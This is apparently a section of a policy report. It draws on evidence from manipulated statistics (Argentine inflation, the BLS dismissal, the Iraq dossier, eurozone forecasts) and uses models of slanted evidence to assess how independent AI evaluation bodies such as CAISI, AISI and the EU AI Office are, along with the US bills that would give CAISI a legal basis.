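In early 2007 the Argentine government took control of the national statistics agency and removed the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. The agency's staff told the public what had happened, and private firms, a think tank and members of Congress then published their own figures. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that these unofficial estimates of annual inflation were on average about 10 percentage points above the official rate. The manipulation lasted until 2015.

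In a monthly survey, households' expectations soon followed the unofficial figures. They clearly didn't believe the official index, but they might have been correcting it or ignoring it. To find out which, Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment in December 2012 with 3,138 adults taking an online opinion survey. About a quarter received no information. The others read one sentence giving the past year's inflation as 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source. All six figures were real, because the agency also published a broader price measure near 20% and a wage index near 30%. Everyone then estimated inflation over the past year.

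| Inflation rate in the message | Average estimate if the source was official | Average estimate if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| No message | 28.3% | 28.3% |

People took the official figures into account but didn't accept them at face value. Their estimates rose with the number they saw, and the same number led to a higher estimate when it came from the government. An official 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% almost the same effect as an unofficial 30%, as one would expect if people added 10 points to whatever the government reported.

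Interpolating between the averages suggests that respondents added 8 or 9 points, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out 10. The earlier examples of a misjudged bias suggest that a discount about 80% of the correct size would be good enough for many cases in the core model.

Investors made a similar correction. In 2007 Argentina had about $50 billion of debt whose payments rose with the official price index. The apparent yield on these bonds, calculated as if the index were accurate, rose from about 5% in 2007 to nearly 15% in 2008. In a comment published with the article, the economist Stefan Nagel notes that this increase matches the bias of about 10 points.

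By Nagel's rough calculation, each year of the manipulation still reduced what the government owed on the bonds by about $5 billion, even though investors knew the index was false. Discounting an official number keeps people from being misled by it but doesn't protect them when their contracts refer to it.

### How far the Argentine result extends

The respondents were unusually likely to be suspicious. Only 24% had voted for President Cristina Kirchner, compared with 54% of voters nationally, and 61% had a college degree, compared with 16% of the population. Cavallo and colleagues report similar results after reweighting the sample to match the country, but if few of the government's less educated supporters took part, reweighting can't show how the rest would have answered.

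Surveys of this kind also exaggerate how much people learn. In earlier work, the same researchers found that only about half of the reaction to such messages was genuine, and the rest may come from people repeating a number they have just seen. Such repetition can't explain why people who saw the same number gave different answers depending on its source. But Ricardo Reis, another commentator on the article, argues that the results don't establish a constant 10-point correction, because other rules for adjusting the figures might also fit them.

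In a separate survey outside supermarkets, the same public looked much less sophisticated. Prices had risen in a year by an average of 1.9% for goods under government price controls and 21.7% for other goods, but shoppers remembered no difference. Reis points out that they reported increases of over 60% for more than 40% of prices, when fewer than 5% had risen that much.

Argentines also had advantages that readers of a technical report rarely have. Inflation affected their rent and wages, so they had good reason to follow it, and they could look up several rival estimates that all showed roughly the same gap. People seem to believe the official figure when they have no reason to suspect an error. Nagel cites a study of Ecuador, where a software bug distorted the inflation statistics for several months and substantially changed people's expectations. This fits the earlier conclusion that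 a slant nobody knows about misleads readers instead of making them cautious.

People may also discount official statistics that are unbiased. In an American survey that Cavallo and colleagues describe, 32% of respondents didn't trust official inflation figures, although experts may well agree that the figures are unbiased. Those respondents expected inflation of 6.4% on average, compared with 4.2% among everyone else. An honest agency can therefore lose some of its value because people think it is biased.

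### The dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), after a weak jobs report that he called "rigged". The administration has never presented evidence of manipulation, according to *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. The index averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week after, an increase of about 50%.

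Two other events that day probably contributed. The jobs report cut earlier estimates of employment by 258,000, and a governor of the Federal Reserve resigned. From past reports, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the revisions account for about 8 of the 127 points. In their preferred calculation, they attribute 18.6% of the remaining points to the dismissal, because that share of articles about uncertainty mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS. This gives 22 points, or 9% of the earlier level. A more generous method gives 83 points. They estimate from earlier research that a 22-point increase lasting one week would reduce American output by about $19 billion. The BLS budget is $704 million.

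The $19 billion figure depends on several debatable steps, including the assumption that counting articles shows how much each event contributed. The index measures newspaper coverage, and newspapers may cover a dismissal at length while their readers continue to trust the data.

Surveys measure trust more directly. According to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, the share of Americans who tend to trust federal statistics was 55–57% in June and August 2025 and 49–51% from December to February. The American Statistical Association reports that it was 51% in September 2026. The association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026) reports that each survey had a little over 1,000 respondents, and that only 2–3% of those invited took part. Even with a perfectly random sample, a difference of 4 points between two such surveys could be due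 to chance. The fall is probably real, since it lasted for several months, but there is no comparison with another country or agency that could link it to the dismissal.

Trust has fallen for subjects that have little to do with the BLS. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about inflation fell from 26% to 18%, and the share for health care fell from 26% to 16%. Trust fell especially sharply among Democrats, which suggests that people judge official information partly by which party is in power. In the model, every reader discounts a report by the same amount. But if each party's supporters discount only the other party's reports, a slanted favourable report may still satisfy the people whose protests the government fears most.

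Readers can lose trust in official figures without assuming that the figures are biased in one direction. A reader who expects the new management to inflate job figures should subtract something from each one, while a reader who expects only confusion should give them all less weight. Liang (2025), in *Perceived Government Statistics Reliability and Economic Expectations*, registered an experiment that could distinguish these reactions. The plan was to tell 160 people about the dismissal and 40 others about a routine change to a price index, then ask everyone to forecast the first published jobs figure for August 2025 and the later figure based on more complete records. If news of the dismissal made people expect the first figure to be too high by a larger margin, they would be correcting for a slant. The registry lists no results.

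### British intelligence before the Iraq war

Evidence about governments is harder to find because ministers rarely take part in experiments. The Butler Report of July 2004 comes closest to a record of how a government used slanted evidence. A committee of five senior public figures, chaired by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined British intelligence on Iraq's weapons. It looked in particular at the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a government body that assesses what the intelligence services collect.

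In September 2002, the government published a dossier based on the JIC's assessments to support its case for action against Iraq. The dossier left out the assessments' warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The inquiry called this "a serious weakness" and found that the wording of the dossier and of Prime Minister Tony Blair may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case" (RFE/RL, 2004). Blair had told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The inquiry said this claim shouldn't have appeared in that form and recorded a suspicion that it was included because it was "eye-catching" (PBS, 2004).

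The inquiry found that the intelligence services had generally reported their material correctly, so it did not portray them as falsifying findings to please ministers. But it wanted more distance between the services and ministers, and concluded that future intelligence chiefs should be "demonstrably beyond influence", according to the Acronym Institute's summary.

Some of the intelligence was wrong before it reached the JIC. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (2004) describes how the Secret Intelligence Service had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes and didn't check its sources well enough. After the war, the Service had to withdraw key claims as unreliable. The analysts knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had tried to deceive United Nations inspectors, and the inquiry thought this had inevitably influenced them. They had good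 reason to distrust Iraq's denials, but they seem to have distrusted them too much.

It is unclear whether the slant made ministers more cautious, though one piece of evidence suggests that they could be cautious about weak intelligence. According to *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004), when the government began to consider military action in March 2002, the intelligence was "insufficiently robust" to show that Iraq was breaking United Nations resolutions. Britain didn't go to war for another year. A defender of the model could attribute the delay to caution after a mixed report, but diplomacy and American plans could also explain it. The government also spent part of that year making a public case with more confidence than its evidence justified.

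The stronger evidence suggests that ministers did not discount the JIC's assessments. RUSI's *Intelligence and the Iraqi Threat* says Britain went to war believing that intelligence showed the weapons existed, and it describes the JIC as "much admired". Ministers who trust their assessors have no reason to discount their reports. Blair's confident public statements don't prove what he believed privately, since he was also trying to persuade Parliament.

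The case in the Butler Report is therefore not a good test of the moderating effect, which requires that ministers know their evidence is slanted and can't see the original. Ministers had access to the JIC's warnings, so omitting them from the dossier could mislead only the public. The unreliable agents could mislead ministers, who didn't know the agents were unreliable and so couldn't correct for it. In the model, neither kind of distortion makes a government more cautious, and the British government did go to war.

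The Gujarat pollution regulator did know that its evidence was bad, and responded by treating the audits as a formality. Neither case is an example of a government that read a mixed report, allowed for its slant and held back for that reason.

### Budget forecasts and independent fiscal councils

A finance ministry that wants to spend more can make its plans look affordable by forecasting high growth and tax revenue. *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compared official European forecasts with what later happened and found that governments were too optimistic, especially during booms.

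Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. Governments over that limit made particularly optimistic forecasts, repeatedly predicting rapid improvements that didn't happen. The rule gave them a reason to do so, because a government in breach could put off spending cuts or tax rises by forecasting that it would soon be back under the limit. Frankel and Schreger conclude that biased forecasts can defeat budget rules. People may learn to discount an optimistic forecast, but a rule based on the forecast is applied without that correction. This supports the earlier argument that a rule on releasing AI systems would work best with an independent agency.

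The bias was smaller in euro countries where an independent fiscal institution produced the forecasts. The difference appeared when governments were over the 3% limit and had most to gain from optimism. This is the best evidence here that independence makes official evidence more accurate, but it doesn't show how much of the difference independence caused. Countries choose whether to create these institutions, and those that do may already take their budgets seriously and might have forecast honestly anyway. Some also adopted national budget rules, which were also associated with smaller biases. The euro area has few members, so it is hard to separate these explanations statistically.

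The forecasts don't settle whether governments discount their own slanted evidence. Frankel and Schreger call the optimism "wishful thinking". If that is literally true, ministers believe their forecasts and spend too much because of them, which is the opposite of the moderating effect. If ministers know the true figures and inflate the forecasts only to satisfy the rule, the false figures don't restrain them. The optimism during booms fits the first explanation better, since people easily assume that good times will last, while the extra optimism above the 3% limit fits the second.

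### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measures whether the public is better off with a slanted agency or an independent one. The Argentine experiment measured beliefs, the American studies measured news coverage and trust, and the European study measured forecast errors. The Butler Report examined one decision, without an honest agency to compare it with. Evidence that people discount a slant supports one premise of the argument, but whether the public is better off also depends on what governments do and how their decisions turn out.

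A direct test would compare many similar decisions, some based on reports from a controlled agency and others on reports from an independent one. Researchers would need to observe:

- the agency's genuine findings as well as its reports, perhaps by repeating a random sample of tests
- how large the decision-maker thought the bias was, and whether she could see the genuine findings
- what she decided after mixed reports
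- whether each policy turned out to be good or bad, including the ones she rejected
- how much the public lost from each kind of mistake.

The outcomes of rejected policies would be the hardest to observe. In the running example with a 6% slant, safe systems that the government holds back account for almost four-fifths of the public's loss, but nobody finds out that a system was safe if it is never released. Researchers could release some of the held-back systems at random, but no government would agree to that if the systems might be dangerous.

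Comparing arrangements would also require many decisions. In the running example, a slanted agency with a cautious government leaves the public better off by only about 0.03 per system than an honest agency with a defiant one. Even if researchers could observe every outcome, they would need about 770 decisions under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. To detect the harm from the slant itself, they would have to compare slanted and honest agencies under equally cautious governments, which would take roughly 70,000 decisions under each arrangement.

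A laboratory experiment avoids most of these problems, because the experimenter knows which policies are good and can run thousands of rounds. Some participants could play a government with a private benefit from going ahead, and others a public that may protest. Some governments would receive honest reports, some would receive slanted reports and know the probability of a false finding, and some would receive slanted reports without knowing about the slant. If the moderating effect is real, governments that know the probability should hold back after mixed reports more often than the others. The New York University experiment on credibility varied how far receivers could trust a sender, but its receivers had nobody to fear and no interest beyond guessing correctly. Even a clear result would come from people playing for a few dollars, so it would not show whether a minister facing an election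 discounts slanted reports as carefully.

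## Applying the models to existing AI evaluation bodies

Without a direct test, the best way to apply the models to existing evaluation bodies is to identify who can put pressure on each body and then check the models' conditions one at a time.

### How exposed the bodies are

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials acted once they realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. The administration didn't disclose why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director,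 Arvind Raman, would fill in. In November, Raman was still filling the role.

CAISI also became less visible. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June CAISI stopped publishing its assessments. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI.

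Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Including half of a two-year government loan, CAISI has about $15 million this year. Published comparisons with AISI therefore imply that the British body has a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

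AISI has more money but no stronger legal basis. Parliament has never passed a law creating it, so ministers can close it or move it, as they did in July. Its leaders have been close to ministers and the security services. Jade Leung had a second job as the Prime Minister's adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

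The EU AI Office is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency. Its head is a Commission official, and the Commission itself decides on fines. But the Office's main duties come from the AI Act, which also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model.

| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Commerce Department, through NIST | Cabinet Office | European Commission |
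| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| What it would take to end its work | A decision by the executive | A decision by ministers | New EU legislation, for its main duties |

### The government's private benefit

The moderating effect requires a government keener on releases than the public is, and the American government often looks like one. In October President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, reporting directly to him and his chief of staff, to keep the United States ahead in AI. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But a president who doesn't believe the warnings may have no private stake in a release and may just be wrong about the risk. Honest evidence can correct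 that kind of mistake, but it can't remove the private benefit that a government gets from a release in the model.

The administration also blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models for nearly three weeks and delayed GPT-5.6, so it does not want every release. British ministers can claim less credit for a release because most of the leading developers are American, although the ministers may hope for investment. The Commission wants Europe to have a strong AI industry, but most of the companies it would restrain are foreign. Its private benefit from a release may therefore be small or even negative.

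Nobody can measure this benefit (*B*) for any of the three. Estimating it would require a record of what each government decided after mixed reports, and the American reports are secret.

### The threat of punishment

American voters showed in November that AI can affect an election. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats who will lead committees from January have promised investigations and will be able to issue subpoenas.

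The poll is weaker evidence than it looks because it combined AI with data centres, which many communities oppose over electricity costs. Voters angry about their electricity bills may not care whether AI models pass their tests. Trump also can't stand for a third term, so voters can punish only his party at the next presidential election. Congress can't punish a release that followed a mixed report until it learns the report was mixed.

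Congress has also voiced concerns more readily than it has acted on them. In September, ten House members from both parties told their leaders that voluntary reporting by companies wasn't enough and asked for independent oversight to be written into law, according to Executive Gov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.

British MPs can question ministers about a bad decision, but a government with a majority can usually survive the embarrassment. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole and by a two-thirds vote. A developer can challenge a fine in court much more easily than a member of the public can challenge the Commission's failure to impose one, so legal pressure on the Commission comes mostly from companies that want leniency.

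Public pressure (*E*) is as hard to measure as private benefit, but in the United States it has probably risen since the summer. If so, the case for independence is now stronger, because in the core model a slant helps only when public pressure is slightly too weak to restrain the government.

### Whether anyone can see the slant

Some influence on CAISI is easy to see. Burns's removal showed what kind of person the White House didn't want in charge, but it revealed more about the administration's attitude to one company than about whether CAISI exaggerates good news.

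Any bias at CAISI may also be less stable than the model assumes. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that CAISI has lost three testing chiefs, including Fall, in about a year, so nobody has had long to learn how any of them reported. The public knows about the centre's latest ties to the White House only through two former officials, who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press to protect current staff, according to ABC News.

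A reader who wants to discount CAISI's findings needs at least a rough idea of its agency bias (*q*). Researchers could measure *q* fairly directly, unlike *B* and *E*. The Gujarat trial did this by repeating the auditors' readings. Similarly, a second team could repeat some of CAISI's tests on the same version of a model, but it would need the developer's permission and access to CAISI's original results as well as its reports.

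### Access to the genuine findings

The core model fits worst here, because it assumes the government sees only the slanted report. During the decisions on Mythos, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. If CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, as ABC News was told, officials there can ask them what the tests found.

It is hard to defend White House influence by appealing to the moderating effect. A closer connection gives the White House more opportunity to slant the published findings, but it also lets officials learn the genuine ones, so they have no reason to become more cautious. Leung's double role gave the British Prime Minister a similar source of genuine findings. In Brussels, the people who evaluate an AI model belong to the institution that decides what to do about it.

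A defender could reply that presidents and prime ministers rarely read test results. The condition may still hold if a manager softens the findings before they reach the decision-maker and the decision-maker knows this happens. Outsiders can't check this without the kind of access to internal papers that the Butler inquiry had.

### Influence on the decision

Mythos and Fable are the best-documented American cases, and CAISI played only a small part in them. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before the government blocked the model. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the President, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The Treasury Secretary and chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. If evidence doesn't affect the decision,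 slanting or protecting it makes little difference to what the government does.

CAISI's work may matter more in less dramatic decisions, such as government purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement. A purchasing officer who can choose between several products may have little private stake in any of them and good reason to read the evaluation results.

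AISI's findings lead developers to fix vulnerabilities, but British ministers can't stop a release. After a bad report, they usually have to decide whether to warn people, put pressure on the company or ask Parliament for new powers. The EU comes closest to the model because the Commission can restrict a system after evaluating it, but it has had those powers only since August, so there is little record to examine. Researchers could study influence on decisions more easily than private benefit, since they could begin by comparing the dates and contents of reports with what governments did next.

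### Governments that prefer restriction or favour one company

The core model has a single policy and a government that leans towards it, but a government may instead be more restrictive than the public. If its agency reports 6% of favourable findings as unfavourable, and tests are still 80% accurate, a mixed report implies a 55% chance that the system is safe, rather than 50%. A government that required a 52% chance would now allow the release, so the slant would make it less restrictive.

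The slant helps only if the public also wants a release after a mixed report, meaning it considers a mistaken ban worse than a mistaken release. When unsafe systems could do great harm, the public itself wants the government to hold back, so the slant has no excess caution to correct.

The American government has treated companies differently. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Officials have also considered restrictions on Chinese developers. CAISI has published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Under its previous name, it also published pre-release tests of American models that it ran with the British institute.

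An agency might slant findings in favour of one company and against another. The next table assumes 1,000 systems from each company, half of them safe, and a single test that is right 80% of the time. It also assumes the agency reports a quarter of the favoured company's failures as passes and a quarter of the other company's passes as failures.

| Company | Systems that pass | Safe systems among those that pass | Safe systems among those that fail |
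|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 625 of 1,000 | 68% | 20% |
| Disfavoured | 375 of 1,000 | 80% | 32% |
| Both | 1,000 of 2,000 | 72.5% | 27.5% |

The overall pass rate is 50%, the same as an honest agency would report, so publishing it would not reveal the tampering. Publishing the pass rate prevents tampering in Lin and Liu's model, but a government that favours one company cares who gets the approvals as well as how many there are. Separate pass rates for each company would help, although the favoured company could say that its systems were safer.

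If readers knew that the agency was slanted but not which company it favoured, they would trust the favoured company too much and the other too little. The disfavoured company would also find it harder to win approval for safe systems. Competition therefore gives some developers a reason to want an independent evaluator, even a strict one.

### Leaks and rival evaluators

Leaks weaken the moderating effect. Suppose half of all falsified reports leak before the government decides. A mixed report that doesn't leak then deserves as much trust as one from an agency with half the bias. If somebody outside the government has introduced a 6% bias and public pressure is 0.02, the government in the running example holds back after a mixed report when there are no leaks, but goes ahead when leaks cut the effective bias to 3%. The leaks also expose half of the disguised warnings, which reduces the harm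 from the bias.

Rival evaluators can expose a slant in an evaluator's findings more reliably than leaks can. CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and testing. Large, repeated differences between two bodies' findings on the same version of a model would be hard to explain without a slant. The absence of CAISI's findings from developers' documents doesn't prove one.

Investigating accidents could serve the same purpose. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November, would create a federal board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate and would need a majority vote to open an investigation, according to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It could reveal that an evaluator had missed or softened a warning, but only after the harm, and it would learn nothing about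 safe systems that the government had held back.

### The bills that would put CAISI into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill is narrower than the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June and then split into separate bills.

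None of the 11 bills that cleared the Science Committee had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte suggested that the House could combine them and vote in December. The draft's safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was revising that bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse.

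The table compares the House Science Committee's version of the narrower bill, from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), with the draft in the U.S. Congress's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Commerce Secretary appoints; no fixed term | Commerce Secretary appoints; no fixed term |
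| Funding authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Publication | The director may publish evaluations | The centre publishes summaries of private audits |
| Testing | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary information for the centre's own assessments; compulsory private audits of large developers |
| Expiry | Five years | Three years |

### Protected tenure and reporting

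Neither text would stop a future administration from dismissing a director after four days. In the narrower bill, the director decides which evaluations to publish, but a director who can lose her job at any time may choose the ones her superiors like. The bill would also give the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would help CAISI reach policymakers, but they wouldn't protect its assessments from pressure by the director's superiors.

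Patacconi and Vikander's model implies that protected tenure is useful when public pressure is strong and harmful only in the narrow range where a slant makes the government cautious. Gailmard and Patty's model also provides a reason for protected tenure, which is that it encourages expertise. Argenziano and Weeds's model implies that a duty to test should come with a duty to publish. The narrower bill requires testing but makes publication optional.

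American law may limit how far Congress can protect the centre's head from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That bureau enforces rules, and similar protection might be more likely to survive in court for a centre that only gives advice. congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require audits by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, and by an inspector general. Those audits would discourage tampering only if they compared test results with published reports as well as checking how the centre spent its money.

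### Separate designers and several evaluators

Alonso and Câmara's model supports having one group design a test and another report its results. The narrower bill already has NIST's laboratories develop testing standards with CAISI's support. Congress could let the laboratories design the tests and CAISI run them. This would help less if the Commerce Secretary could influence both groups, because designers who expected to explain failures to the Secretary would have the same reason to be lenient as the people reporting them.

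Under the Great American AI Act, private auditors would propose their own methods, and CAISI would have to find those methods adequate before granting a licence. That approval could work like the limit on the false-pass rate discussed earlier. But each developer would hire its own auditor from the licensed firms and could look for the most lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did. The draft partly corrects for this by letting CAISI order extra audits to "reproduce or validate" findings.

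The models of advocacy support adding a second evaluator mainly when this leads to a second test. Having CAISI and the NSA both read the results of one test would add much less. A second body that answers to a different political superior is more useful for exposing a slant, provided it can report a disagreement without the first body's permission.

### Binding release thresholds

In the core model's earlier comparison, a binding rule combined with an honest agency did best at every level of public pressure. The closest proposal to such a rule is the American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. The NSA would review powerful models, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing them. However, the NSA would not be an independent evaluator, because its director serves under the President.

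The bill also lets the developer release the model if the government doesn't finish its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, MeriTalk reports. A government that wanted to allow a release after a mixed report could therefore finish late. If it did so every time, the public's loss in the running example would rise from 840 back to 1,160 per 10,000 systems. Removing the deadline, however, would let a government hostile to one company delay its products indefinitely without finding anything wrong with them. Requiring the government to explain each missed deadline to Congress would make both tactics riskier.

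The Great American AI Act sets no comparable threshold. Its auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves anyone who wants a favourable answer a lot of room to argue for one. Developers would need an audit but, as Transformer notes, wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

Both texts would also make a binding rule harder to apply. CAISI would need a company's consent to publish information the company supplied, and no American government could use that information to regulate the activity concerned. Companies might share more as a result, and unlike the agency in Tai's model, CAISI wouldn't have to be lenient in return. But the evidence would have less influence on decisions. It is unclear whether the restriction would cover the results of CAISI's own tests or only what the company handed over.

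### Relocation or a statutory mandate

The narrower bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, State or War. A move would change which officials could influence the centre, but some still could. The War Department would be an awkward choice to oversee a body that tests Anthropic's models, given its dispute with the company. The Energy Department has expertise in national security, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

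Under Turner's model, CAISI should have cautious leaders if it stays in a department that promotes economic growth. That argument fails if the overseer can replace those leaders as soon as they become inconvenient.

A statutory mandate would make CAISI harder to close, but on its own would do little to protect CAISI's findings. Both texts would also expire after a few years, and a director who needed Congress to renew the centre would have reason to avoid offending the majority party shortly before the renewal.

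The draft's funding plan offers better protection. CAISI could collect fees from large developers and licensed auditors and spend them without a new appropriation each year. It would set the fees by public rule and could charge no more than its costs, so a developer couldn't reward a lenient finding by paying more. The money would come from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. The $20 million in the narrower bill would be only about a quarter of AISI's budget, and Obernolte himself called it "insufficient". He proposed $100 million in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.
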